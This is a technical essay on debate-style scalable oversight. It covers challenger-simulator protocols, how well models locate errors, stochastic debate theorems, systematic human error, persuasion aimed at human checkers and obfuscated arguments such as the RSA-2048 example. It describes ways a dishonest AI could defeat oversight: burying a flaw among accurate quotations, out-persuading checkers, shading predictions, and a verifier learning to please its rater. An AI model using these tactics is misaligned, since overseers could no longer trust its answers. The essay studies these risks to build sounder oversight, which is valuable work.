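Under the challenge protocol, a model loses if it rejects a flawed argument for the wrong reason. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts analyse 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its reasons matched the experts' analysis for only 55.1% of all invalid proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections might therefore have failed if it had needed to name the faulty step. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of invalid proofs and accepted 96.4% of valid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs more often, and in 94 of 95 cases it did so because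 it was too strict, such as by treating a conventional omission as a serious error. The proofs were harder to judge than an ordinary sample because the researchers kept those on which a verifying model had given inconsistent verdicts.

Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find the first false step in solutions to physics questions, without showing them the right answer, and recorded which step each model chose. Three strong models had written the 237 solutions in numbered steps, and 107 of the solutions contained an error. One of the eight models had also written a third of the solutions.

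| Verdict on a flawed solution | Share |
|---|---|
| Named the first false step | 26.1% |
| Named an earlier step | 14.7% |
| Named a later step | 20.9% |
| Named no step | 38.3% |

Any step before the first error is correct by definition, so a challenger who named one would lose. A later step could be a separate error or merely follow from the first, so the average challenger here would have won between 26% and 47% of the time. That average covers eight models, some of them weak. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, reported an error in 72.6% of flawed solutions and only 3.9% of clean ones, though a model can report an error without naming the right step.

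People also had trouble finding the exact step where a solution first went wrong. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on which step contained the first error. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be defensible choices between neighbouring steps.

The models also relied heavily on the final answer when judging a solution. Yeadon and colleagues told seven of them that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. The models then accepted the solution in 98 of 177 cases where they had previously named the exact error. A challenger that trusts the simulator's answer could overlook errors in the same way.

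Many wrong steps do not affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps depend on which in models' reasoning and found that only 14.4% of erroneous steps led to a wrong final answer. Most belonged to lines of thought that the model never used. In the protocol, a challenger could get a correct answer rejected by pointing to such an error, so the simulator should write only the steps that the judge's procedure requires and leave out abandoned attempts.

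Dividing the trace differently might help the challenger. But when Yeadon and colleagues showed the models one step at a time, along with the earlier steps but not the later ones, the rate at which they located the error exactly fell from 26.1% to 19.6%. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had more success by rewriting a proof as separate blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion. A model then checked each block by itself. On 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, this method found more errors than reading the whole paper did, at any given rate of false objections. The blocks resemble trace lines with fixed inputs, which the steps in Yeadon and colleagues' test lacked.

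### Training one model to criticise and another to check the criticism

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a "verifier" to critique mathematical proofs. Experts gave each proof a score, *s*, of 0 for a serious error, 0.5 for a minor one or 1 for a complete proof. The verifier listed any problems it found and gave its own score, *s*′. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

A verifier that gives 0 to a proof that deserves 0 earns the full reward even if it has invented the error. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues used experts' ratings to train a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They multiply the reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented error rated 0 earns nothing. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs remained as accurate as before.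 But those ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so part of the improvement may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

Together the two models could label new proofs:

1. The verifier analyses a proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier votes several times on each analysis that reports a problem.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive these votes, the proof gets that score.
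4. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. The prover trained against the verifier solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

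Li and colleagues call this a "debate-like" training protocol. It supports the idea that checking a proposed error is easier than finding one, and it supports using a separate challenger. When a model had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. But no person settles the individual disputes, and the verifier criticises a whole proof instead of picking one line to decide the outcome. If the verifier always misses an error in a proof, that proof enters the training data as correct, with a score of 1.

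### Whether retries help

Results from Kong and colleagues show that misses are not independent. Their specially trained verifier rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs in a held-out set. When they ran it eight times and rejected a proof if any run objected, it rejected 85.0%. If the misses had been independent, all eight runs would have missed fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000, but they missed 15%. Acceptance of valid proofs fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

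Majority voting helps less, because it discards an error that only one run in eight flags. Pandit and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over up to 16 short attempts gave almost no gain for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model. A single attempt with longer reasoning raised the model's score for judging steps from 59.7 to 70.9. Reruns may help smaller models more than large ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models were up to about 10% less accurate than frontier models but up to about 25% less consistent from one attempt to the next.

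Pooling the findings of different models helps more than rerunning the same ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Rerunning the same general-purpose models found no additional errors, but together the models caught 91, and adding two commercial reviewing tools brought the total to 93. Pooling would also combine the models' false objections, which Litvak didn't measure.

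Another approach separates finding errors from checking them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, had a model propose errors in the whole solution and in successively smaller parts of it. The model then judged separately whether each proposed error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. They compared this with voting, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. With GPT-OSS-120B on university competition problems, voting rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions and their method rejected 70.4%. Further training on the checking task raised its rate to 89.6%.

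In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found a related pattern in machine-checked logic, where models often wrote faulty inferences that they rejected when shown them alone. A challenger could therefore propose many candidate lines, test each one privately with its stated inputs, and show the person only the best one.

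### Mathematics, code and open-ended work

A wrong step in mathematics doesn't follow from earlier ones, and a person can often demonstrate a bug in code by running the program. Several lines of the caffeine review can't be checked in either way. The closest evidence of how well models find errors in such lines comes from planting errors in scientific papers.

For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a slightly altered decimal to a citation that reversed the cited study's conclusion. The table gives the share that GPT-5.5 caught with detailed instructions.

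| Type of error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 79.5% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 91.1% |
| General, such as contradictions within the paper | 72.7% | 84.4% |
| Misreported citations | 18.2% | 57.8% |

Citation errors are the kind most relevant to a literature review. If line 291 misreports the methods of study 37, the challenger can find out only by opening the study. Skepthical, a reviewing system built by the same researchers, must read the cited papers, and it caught 46.7% of citation errors in astrophysics. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the papers but never did, and it caught 26.7%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models already knew much of the literature. A developer should therefore require the challenger to open each source.

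Recalculation helps for the same reason. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code caught more errors than the same model without tools, by 12 percentage points for numerical errors and 16 for mathematical ones. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), an ordinary program caught all 553 faults planted in recorded research results, while language models with the same evidence caught about 60%. The theory's challenger also recalculates, running the judge's procedure itself and comparing the results, whereas most of these tests ask a model to proofread. For mechanical lines, such as the final decision to include a study, a program can do the comparison.

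Omissions are harder to find. All seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's study were deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. A challenger can't point to a missing line unless the judge's procedure requires that line.

Models sometimes detect an error but don't report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested reviewing systems on 115 papers with one planted error each, in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system reported 27% of the errors, and some of the others appeared in its working log.

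There is much less evidence on natural errors in open-ended work. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 retracted papers with 29 known errors, but all the errors were in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them in a single attempt, and Google's tool, which uses far more computation, found 89.7%. Nobody has a comparable set of literature reviews in which experts have marked every unsound judgement.

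### What to measure before trusting a challenger

A developer needs flawed traces of two kinds. In the first kind, the developer plants the errors, and so knows where they are and can vary their type, position and severity. After changing a line, the developer should recalculate every later line that depends on it. Otherwise a later line will contradict the changed one, which makes the test easier and creates a second faulty line. The set of traces should include omissions as well as false statements.

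Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own, so the developer needs examples of those too. Strong models can write traces for questions with known answers, and experts can then mark the faulty lines. The set should also include traces without errors. The challenger should never see the right answer, because it could then tell from a wrong conclusion that the trace contains an error.

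| Measurement | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Share of flawed traces in which the named line fails the checker's test | How often the challenger would win |
| Share of flawed traces that the challenger accepts | How often it misses the error entirely |
| Share of flawed traces in which the named line passes | How often it blames a correct line |
| Share of clean traces that it disputes | How often it would discredit a sound answer |
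| Errors that every repeated run misses | How far retries can help |
| Errors that a different model finds | Whether a mixed team would do better |

The result should also be compared with a simple baseline. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records from AI research agents, 68.1% of first errors occurred at the first step. A program that always blamed that step would seem to locate errors well without reading the records.

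A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. Ten misses in 100 flawed traces are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 17%, and no misses in 100 are compatible with a rate of 3%. As with the simulator's predictions, the developer should report results for each type of line separately and judge the challenger by the type it does worst on. Because training can change where a dishonest simulator puts its errors, the developer has to repeat the measurements on traces from the latest simulator.

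## Checking a step when human judgement varies

The protocols described so far require a perfect trace. Suppose an honest simulator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a slip on each line, independent of the other lines. The chance that all 1,024 lines of the caffeine review are correct is then 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 36%. In the other 64% of traces, a challenger that finds a slip wins, even if the review's answer is right.

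The simulator could remove most slips by working out each line three times and taking the majority answer. If the slips are independent, the majority is wrong on about three lines in a million, leaving 99.7% of traces with no wrong lines. But voting can't help with a line on which people disagree. Suppose three quarters of trial statisticians would say that study 37 has a clear methodological flaw. "Clear flaw" is then the best possible entry for line 295, but the checker will still reject it if the statistician it asks is from the other quarter. A challenger with no real objection could dispute the most contested line in the trace and win up to half the time.

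Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give a third protocol, in which the simulator predicts how people's answers would divide.

### A probability for every line

The simulator now claims that the judge's procedure would answer yes with probability at least 2/3. The models go through the trace in order, and for each line:

1. The simulator states the probability that the line should read "yes", given the earlier entries it depends on.
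2. Each model supplies a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The two numbers are added, and any whole part is dropped.
4. If the result is no larger than the stated probability, the line reads "yes". Otherwise it reads "no".
5. The challenger either lets the line stand or stops the run.

If the challenger stops the run, the checker asks many people that one query and compares the share who say yes with the stated probability. The challenger wins if the gap reaches a set tolerance; otherwise the simulator wins. If the challenger never stops the run, the last line determines the outcome.

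In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the simulator gives a probability of 0.75 that people will find a clear flaw in a study. Suppose this happens on line 295, and the two random numbers are 0.62 and 0.71. Their sum is 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33. Since 0.33 is below 0.75, the line reads "clear flaw" and line 296 excludes the study. In another run, the result might be 0.91, and the study would stay in. Both traces are legitimate, because a real statistician could have ruled either way.

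The shared random number matters because a simulator that controlled the draws could state the right probability on all 400 human judgements and still choose every outcome. The sum is evenly spread between 0 and 1 if at least one of the two numbers is and the numbers are independent. Separate copies of the models supply the numbers, so neither model can adjust its number in response to the other's. A developer can also let an ordinary program draw the number, as in the code for the protocol that Irving (2023) posted in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*.

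The challenger can stop a run only once, and the simulator wins if the challenger stops at a line it predicted well. The challenger no longer has a reason to gamble on lines where people disagree, because a simulator that predicts three quarters of people will agree is right when three quarters do.

Slips still matter because the probability on a mechanical line is always 0 or 1, so a wrong entry there is off by the full amount. The proof allows an honest model one bad estimate per 50*T* lines, which is one in 51,200 for the review. One slip per 1,000 lines is about fifty times too many, but the three-vote version would meet the requirement.

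### Why the honest side wins three times in five

By Theorem 6.2, an honest simulator has at least a 3/5 chance of winning when the true answer is yes, and any simulator has at most a 2/5 chance of winning when the true answer is no. As before, this holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

The proof compares the debate with an ordinary run of the judge's procedure. Suppose the simulator states 0.7505 on line 295 when the true share is 0.75, and the challenger lets the line stand. The line then reads "clear flaw" with probability 0.7505. That probability would be the same if the procedure had consulted a slightly different group of people, 75.05% of whom saw a flaw. A small error by the simulator therefore has the same effect as a small change in the oracle.

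The induction applies this idea from the last line back to the first. If the run reaches the last line, the checker accepts whatever that line contains, so the debate and the procedure agree. If the challenger stops the run at an earlier line, the checker's sample supports an honest simulator at least 49 times in 50. If the challenger doesn't stop it, the run continues as if one more of the oracle's probabilities had changed slightly, and the induction already covers the remaining lines. By line 1, the whole debate is nearly equivalent to running the procedure with an oracle that is slightly off on every query.

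The proof then subtracts three small losses from the 2/3 it started with. The altered oracle costs at most 1/150. The chance that the checker's sample is misleading costs a factor of 49/50, and so does the chance that the simulator badly misestimates some line:

(2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.63.

When the answer is no, the corresponding sum is 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50, which is exactly 2/5.

Most of the uncertainty comes from assuming that the procedure gives the right answer only two times in three. If it were right 95% of the time, the same calculation would give an honest simulator about a 91% chance of winning. Repeating the procedure also reduces the uncertainty. If the honest side wins three runs in five on average, the majority result of about 130 independent runs is right 99% of the time.

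An honest challenger estimates the probability for each line and stops the run when the stated probability is too far from its own estimate. The proof divides the simulator's possible errors into three ranges. The sizes below are for a procedure that is not very sensitive to individual judgements (*K* = 1, in the notation explained next).

| Error in the stated probability | What the honest challenger does | Result |
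|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 percentage points | Almost never stops | The error acts as a small change in the oracle |
| 0.25 to 0.5 points | May or may not stop | It almost always wins if it stops, and the error is still small if it doesn't |
| 0.5 points or more | Almost always stops | The checker's sample almost always exposes the error |

The middle range exists because the challenger also works from an estimate, so it can't reliably distinguish an error just below its limit from one just above.

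### How far small errors can move the answer

A simulator could shade all its predictions slightly in the same direction, with each error too small for the checker to detect. Whether this changes the final answer depends on the procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the effect with a number *K*. A procedure M is *K*-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

the change in the probability that M answers yes < *K* × the largest change in the oracle's probability on any query.

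For example, if *K* is 5, shifting people's answers by at most one percentage point changes the final result by less than five points. The table shows three procedures that each use 1,024 human judgements.

| Procedure | *K* in general | *K* for 1,024 judgements | *K*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one judgement at random and adopt it | About 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the majority, when opinion is evenly split | About 0.8√*T* | 26 | 650 |
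| Answer yes only if every judgement is yes, when each is almost certain to be | About *T* | 1,024 | 1 million |

In the first procedure, if every judgement becomes one point more likely to be yes, so does the answer.

A majority vote is more sensitive to small changes when judgements are evenly split. Raising the chance of a yes on each judgement from 50% to 51% adds about ten yes votes on average, while the number of yes votes typically varies by about 16 from run to run. The chance of a yes majority therefore rises from about 50% to about 74%.

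The third procedure is the most fragile. If every judgement is certain to be yes, the procedure's answer is also certain to be yes. If each judgement is only 99.9% likely to be yes, the chance that all of them are yes falls to 36%, by the same calculation as for the simulator's slips.

A clear majority is much safer than a close one. If each judgement has a 75% chance of being yes, people's answers would have to shift by about 25 percentage points before the majority changed, so *K* is at most 4 however many judgements there are. Li and colleagues similarly contrast a claim supported by 50 of 99 papers with one supported by two thirds of them. In the caffeine review, *K* will be small if the combined trials show a clear effect and large if the result is close to the threshold for answering yes.

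Asking more people can make individual lines more stable. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If 75% of people would say yes, a majority of nine says yes about 95% of the time. But if 52% would say yes, a majority of nine does so only about 55% of the time, and small errors in the simulator's prediction grow by a factor of about two and a half. Asking more people therefore helps little on lines where people are almost evenly split, and those lines cause most of the trouble.

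*K* also determines how much human time the protocol saves. After a dispute, the checker needs a number of answers proportional to *K*², while carrying out the whole procedure once with real people takes at most *T* answers. The protocol therefore saves human time only if *K* is well below √*T*, which is 32 for the review. The evenly split majority is already too sensitive to save much time. Every procedure of *T* steps satisfies the theorem's condition for some *K* of about *T*, but in the worst case the checker would need around *T*² answers to settle one line.

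### Twenty million answers about one line

The theorem describes the number of human answers as constant when *K* is constant, meaning that it doesn't grow with the length of the trace. It can still be enormous. The published protocol uses a number *d*, equal to 150*K* rounded up, and sets the tolerance at 1/(4*d*). At *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, a sixth of a percentage point. The checker then needs

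192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million

answers to the disputed query. People could do all the screening in the caffeine review with 400 judgements. At *K* = 2, the figure rises to about 80 million. Even at *K* = 1, these constants save human time only for procedures that involve more than about 20 million judgements.

The honest models need even more samples, about 50 million per line in the review, because their estimates must be reliable on all 1,024 lines. The samples are simulated answers, so they take no human time, and a model that could output an accurate probability directly would not need them.

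Part of the checker's figure comes from a loose step in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the share of yes answers among *N* independent people misses the true share by *s* or more to

2e^(−2*Ns*²).

With this in place of the weaker bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used, about 3.3 million answers would give the same certainty.

The narrow tolerance accounts for most of the rest, because halving the tolerance quadruples the number of people needed. With a tolerance of 0.1, or ten percentage points, 185 people are enough for 95% confidence. The last three columns show the most the final result could change if the simulator skewed every prediction by the full tolerance.

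| Tolerance | People needed (95% confidence) | Shift at *K* = 1 | Shift at *K* = 4 | Shift at *K* = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 10 points | 40 points | No useful limit |
| 0.05 | 738 | 5 points | 20 points | No useful limit |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 1 point | 4 points | 26 points |
| 1/600 | About 664,000 | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 4 points |

Suppose the simulator has stated a 0.75 probability that a statistician would find a clear flaw in study 37, and the checker asks 185 statisticians. The simulator wins if between 121 and 157 of them find one. It loses about 99% of the time if the true share of statisticians who would find a clear flaw is 90%, but usually wins if that share is 80%, even though its estimate is then five points off.

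This may be good enough when *K* is 1. Shading every line by ten points could raise a dishonest simulator's chance from about 33% to about 43%, which is still below one half. At *K* = 4, the same shading could decide the outcome. The sample of 185 is also enough only if an honest simulator's prediction is exact. If that prediction may be off by 0.05, the sample has to be accurate to within 0.05 as well, which takes 738 people. Either number is a lot of trial statisticians to consult about one line, so a developer would probably have to accept a wider tolerance or use such samples for only a few disputes.

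Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with Lean 4, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The Lean version uses different constants from the paper's, and they advise trusting Lean's where the two differ, so the 20 million applies only to the protocol as printed. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the notes that accompany the code, the formal proof shows that the protocol gives the right result with the required probabilities. The proof counts oracle queries but not other computing time or memory. It requires the Lipschitz condition only for the question being debated, while the paper requires it for every question the procedure might receive. This makes the formal theorem slightly stronger, since a procedure may be very sensitive on one question and stable on another.

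Irving called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper a "baby step". A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that people answer as the definitions require.

### Disagreement that follows a pattern

The theorem treats each human answer as an independent random draw whose probability depends on the query. Queries differ in how close they come to having a settled answer. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compared ratings of physical therapy trials that appeared in more than one review, using the older version of the Cochrane tool.

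| Question about the trial | Reviews that agreed | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff enrolling participants know the next assignment? | 90.4% | 0.82 |
| Was the random assignment sound? | 85.1% | 0.69 |
| Did the trial report its results selectively? | 66.7% | 0.45 |
| Were outcome data missing? | 61.6% | 0.37 |

Reviewers agreed no better than chance (κ = −0.04) on whether participants and staff knew who was receiving which treatment. An honest simulator should therefore assign probabilities near 0 or 1 for the first question, and often intermediate ones for the last. As a rough guide, if there were only two possible answers and all trials were equally hard, two reviewers who agreed 62% of the time would each give the more common answer about 74% of the time.

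But reviewers also differ systematically. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, a separate panel rated 108 physical therapy trials from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Overall agreement between the two groups was barely better than chance (κ = 0.02). Most of the disagreement came from 45 trials that Cochrane's reviewers had rated as having a high risk of bias and the panel rated as unclear. Each group seems to have had its own rating habit. A larger sample from either group would measure its habit more precisely but wouldn't show which group was right.

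A person's habits also make their judgements consistent from one line to the next. Suppose the review has 20 borderline studies, and half of all statisticians are strict enough to reject them all, while the other half are lenient enough to accept them all. The protocol draws each line separately, so nearly every trace rejects between 6 and 14 of the studies. No statistician would do that, and the review could reach a conclusion that neither kind would endorse. Whoever writes the procedure can avoid this by settling, before the first study, how strictly to read the criterion.

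### When most people are wrong

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that people share. Suppose study 37 has a serious flaw that 80% of statisticians overlook. The right prediction on line 295 is then a 20% chance of "clear flaw", and a simulator that gives it wins any dispute. A challenger that can detect the flaw can't win by stopping the run, because about 20% of the statisticians sampled will see the flaw, however large the sample. Training would therefore reward both models for predicting the statisticians' mistake.

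Such a failure doesn't count as an error under Theorem 6.2, which defines the right answer as whatever the judge's procedure usually returns when people answer the queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the theorem only partly addresses fallible judgement. They leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on a random subset of queries, or on any subset up to a certain size. They also ask whether the honest models could work from an approximate copy of the oracle. The theorem already allows for very small prediction errors, below about 0.08 percentage points at *K* = 1, but real models' predictions of expert ratings are much less accurate.

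*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a proposal from AISI, tries to protect against human errors whose locations are unknown. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. The challenger may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace people's answers with any others. If both players have unlimited computing power, the simulator can win exactly when its argument holds under every such replacement. In the caffeine review, an ε of 1% would let the challenger overturn any 4 of the 400 screening verdicts. A review whose answer depended on three of those verdicts would fail, even if all three were right.

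It is hard to decide which questions the 1% should refer to. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but the models could steer the debate towards unusual questions that people nearly always get wrong. Measuring errors on the questions that arise in debates avoids this problem, but a low error rate there is still an assumption. Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could measure ε when many of these questions have no known answers. For some questions, a developer could compare quick answers with those of a larger expert team that had more time. This would reveal errors caused by haste but miss any that the experts also make.

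The table compares how the main results treat the two problems.

| Result | Answers that vary at random | Answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems 5.1, 5.3 and 7.1 (fixed answers) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Theorems 6.2 and 7.2 (varying answers) | Covered | Not covered, apart from very small shifts in probability |
| Chen and colleagues' single-model proofs | Not covered | A small fraction, if the procedure's result doesn't depend on them |
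| Li and colleagues' protocol | Not covered | Not covered directly, though it rejects arguments that small errors could overturn |
| AISI's proposal | Left to the judge's procedure, which must ask enough people | Up to a fraction ε, but only for models with unlimited computing power |

When a developer already suspects a particular error, changing the question may help. For example, if statisticians tend to miss failures of randomisation when asked about flaws in general, the developer can ask directly whether the two groups differed at the start of the trial. Rephrasing works only when the mistake depends on the wording. People who lack the knowledge to recognise the flaw will probably miss it however the question is worded.

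### Persuasion aimed at the checker

A model can also deliberately cause checkers to make the same error. Something that misleads one checker may mislead most of a panel of 185, and the panel's average will then reflect how well the model persuaded them.

Current models are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated a UK policy position, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, it still shifted opinions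 by 4.1 points more than they did.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a persuader was inaccurate, as the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

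The challenge protocol leaves much less room for this. The challenger sends only a signal to stop, without an argument, and the simulator gives only a probability. Neither talks to the checker, who looks at one line and its inputs. The task is also different, because a statistician who judges a trial against a written criterion has something to check, while a person with an opinion on immigration may not. So the size of the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments is weak evidence of how often a simulator could mislead a checker.

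However, some of the simulator's choices still affect what the checker sees. In the quotations on line 291, for example, the simulator could hide the paragraph that reveals a flaw among twenty reassuring ones, each accurately quoted. The instructions to quote every passage about methods would justify including them. The procedure can limit the total length, fix the order of the quotations and keep the simulator's own commentary out of the query. But if the length limit is too tight, relevant passages would again be left out, which caused errors in Ought's experiments.

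The AI systems' persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who returned five to ten months later. This fading offers little protection here, because a checker's verdict counts as soon as it is given.

A developer can test for the problem by splitting the people who answer a disputed query into two groups. One group receives the material the simulator selected, and the other receives the original trial report and has time to read it. With 185 people in each group, the comparison would reliably detect only differences larger than about ten percentage points. Pooling the results of many disputes would reveal smaller differences, as long as the developer records whether each difference favoured the simulator.

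## Arguments whose flaw neither model can find

In every protocol so far, the honest challenger finds errors by running the judge's procedure and comparing the results. For the caffeine review, that means working through 1,024 lines. If the procedure took a trillion lines, the simulator couldn't write out the trace and the challenger couldn't run the procedure. The simulator could state only summary claims, such as "every screening decision in the first quarter of the review is right", and the challenger would have to know which one was false. The challenger can't do this with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither model can feasibly locate, even though both may know it exists.

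*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the procedure can be this long even when the model reaches its answer quickly. If the number of steps in the version a person can judge were the cube of the number in the version an AI system can judge, 10,000 steps would become a trillion.

Summary claims also save a lot of work when the challenger does know where to look. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. A second model objects that one function returns the wrong value. The two narrow the dispute to which version of a library the company runs, and a person looks it up. With a full trace, the first model would have to document every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

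### Looking for a divisor of 8,051

Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime. It isn't, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Any number that isn't prime has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, which here is about 89.7. A dishonest simulator defending the answer "prime" can therefore make four claims.

| Claim | True or false |
|---|---|
| No number from 2 to 23 divides 8,051 | True |
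| No number from 24 to 45 divides it | True |
| No number from 46 to 67 divides it | True |
| No number from 68 to 89 divides it | False, because 83 does |

The challenger can know that 8,051 isn't prime without knowing any divisor. If *p* is an odd prime, 2 to the power *p* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. But 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ leaves a remainder of 2,274 when divided by 8,051. A computer can work this out with about a dozen squarings, and the result doesn't reveal the divisors, 83 and 97. The Miller–Rabin test, which programmers use in practice, is a more reliable version of the same idea.

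So the challenger is certain that one of the four claims is false but has no reason to pick one over another. If it guesses 46 to 67, the simulator splits that range into smaller ones, makes only true claims about them, and wins. If it guesses 68 to 89, the simulator splits that range too, and the challenger has to guess again. Its chance of reaching 83 is 1 in 88. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the simulator's copies can all give the same answers about every range.

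A full trace removes the problem. It would have 88 lines, one for each possible divisor, and line 82 would have to contain the false claim that 83 doesn't divide 8,051. The challenger does the same 88 divisions and points out that line, and the checker confirms the error with one division.

### The same argument for a 617-digit number

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), use the same kind of argument about RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit (617-digit) number that is the product of two secret primes. The widely used RSA encryption system depends on such numbers being hard to factor. A primality test still takes only about 2,000 squarings, but a trace of trying every possible divisor up to the square root would have about 10³⁰⁸ lines.

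The argument from summary claims stays short. If the simulator splits the range into four each time, 512 rounds are enough to reach a single candidate, and the challenger would have to guess right in all of them. The simulator can do this without having computed the factors, as long as it places the boundaries so that each range seems equally likely to contain one.

This example depends on factoring being infeasible, and AI systems made progress on factoring in 2026. In September, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing software and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026). RSA-2048 is still out of reach of ordinary computers, as Ivezic explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).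 By the usual formula for the best general method, factoring it would take roughly 35 billion times as much computation as RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years.

In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys, but 2,048-bit keys remained secure (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). Later that month, Google's Cogentic system proved that a deterministic method can factor any whole number in L[1/3] time. The best earlier proven result, from 1992, was L[1/2] (Faisal, *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, 2026). In this notation, L[0] is polynomial time and L[1] is exponential, so the new method is still slower than polynomial.

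Rumours of a more serious break also circulated. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, identified one rumoured result as a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, which other encryption systems rely on. He had no specific information about imminent danger to current encryption, but couldn't entirely dismiss the other rumours. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use", but did not name an algorithm. Three days later, Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, found no public evidence that anyone had broken RSA-2048.

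So neither model could factor it with publicly known methods. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, as *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026) notes. A fast factoring method would invalidate this example, but the general problem would remain, since it arises whenever a model can show that something exists without being able to find it.

### Players with unlimited computing power

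The problem does not arise in the theorems about PSPACE and cross-examination, because they assume players with unlimited computing power. A challenger with that power would factor RSA-2048 and name the right range.

Barnes and Christiano expected real models to have limited power, but they had hoped that a trained model's internal concepts would let it find its way through an enormous argument without working through every step. They came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest model has limited power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that it could verify with its own computing resources. In complexity terms, two polynomial-time players can justify only answers in the class MA, the problems whose answers have polynomial-length proofs that a fast checker can verify using random numbers.

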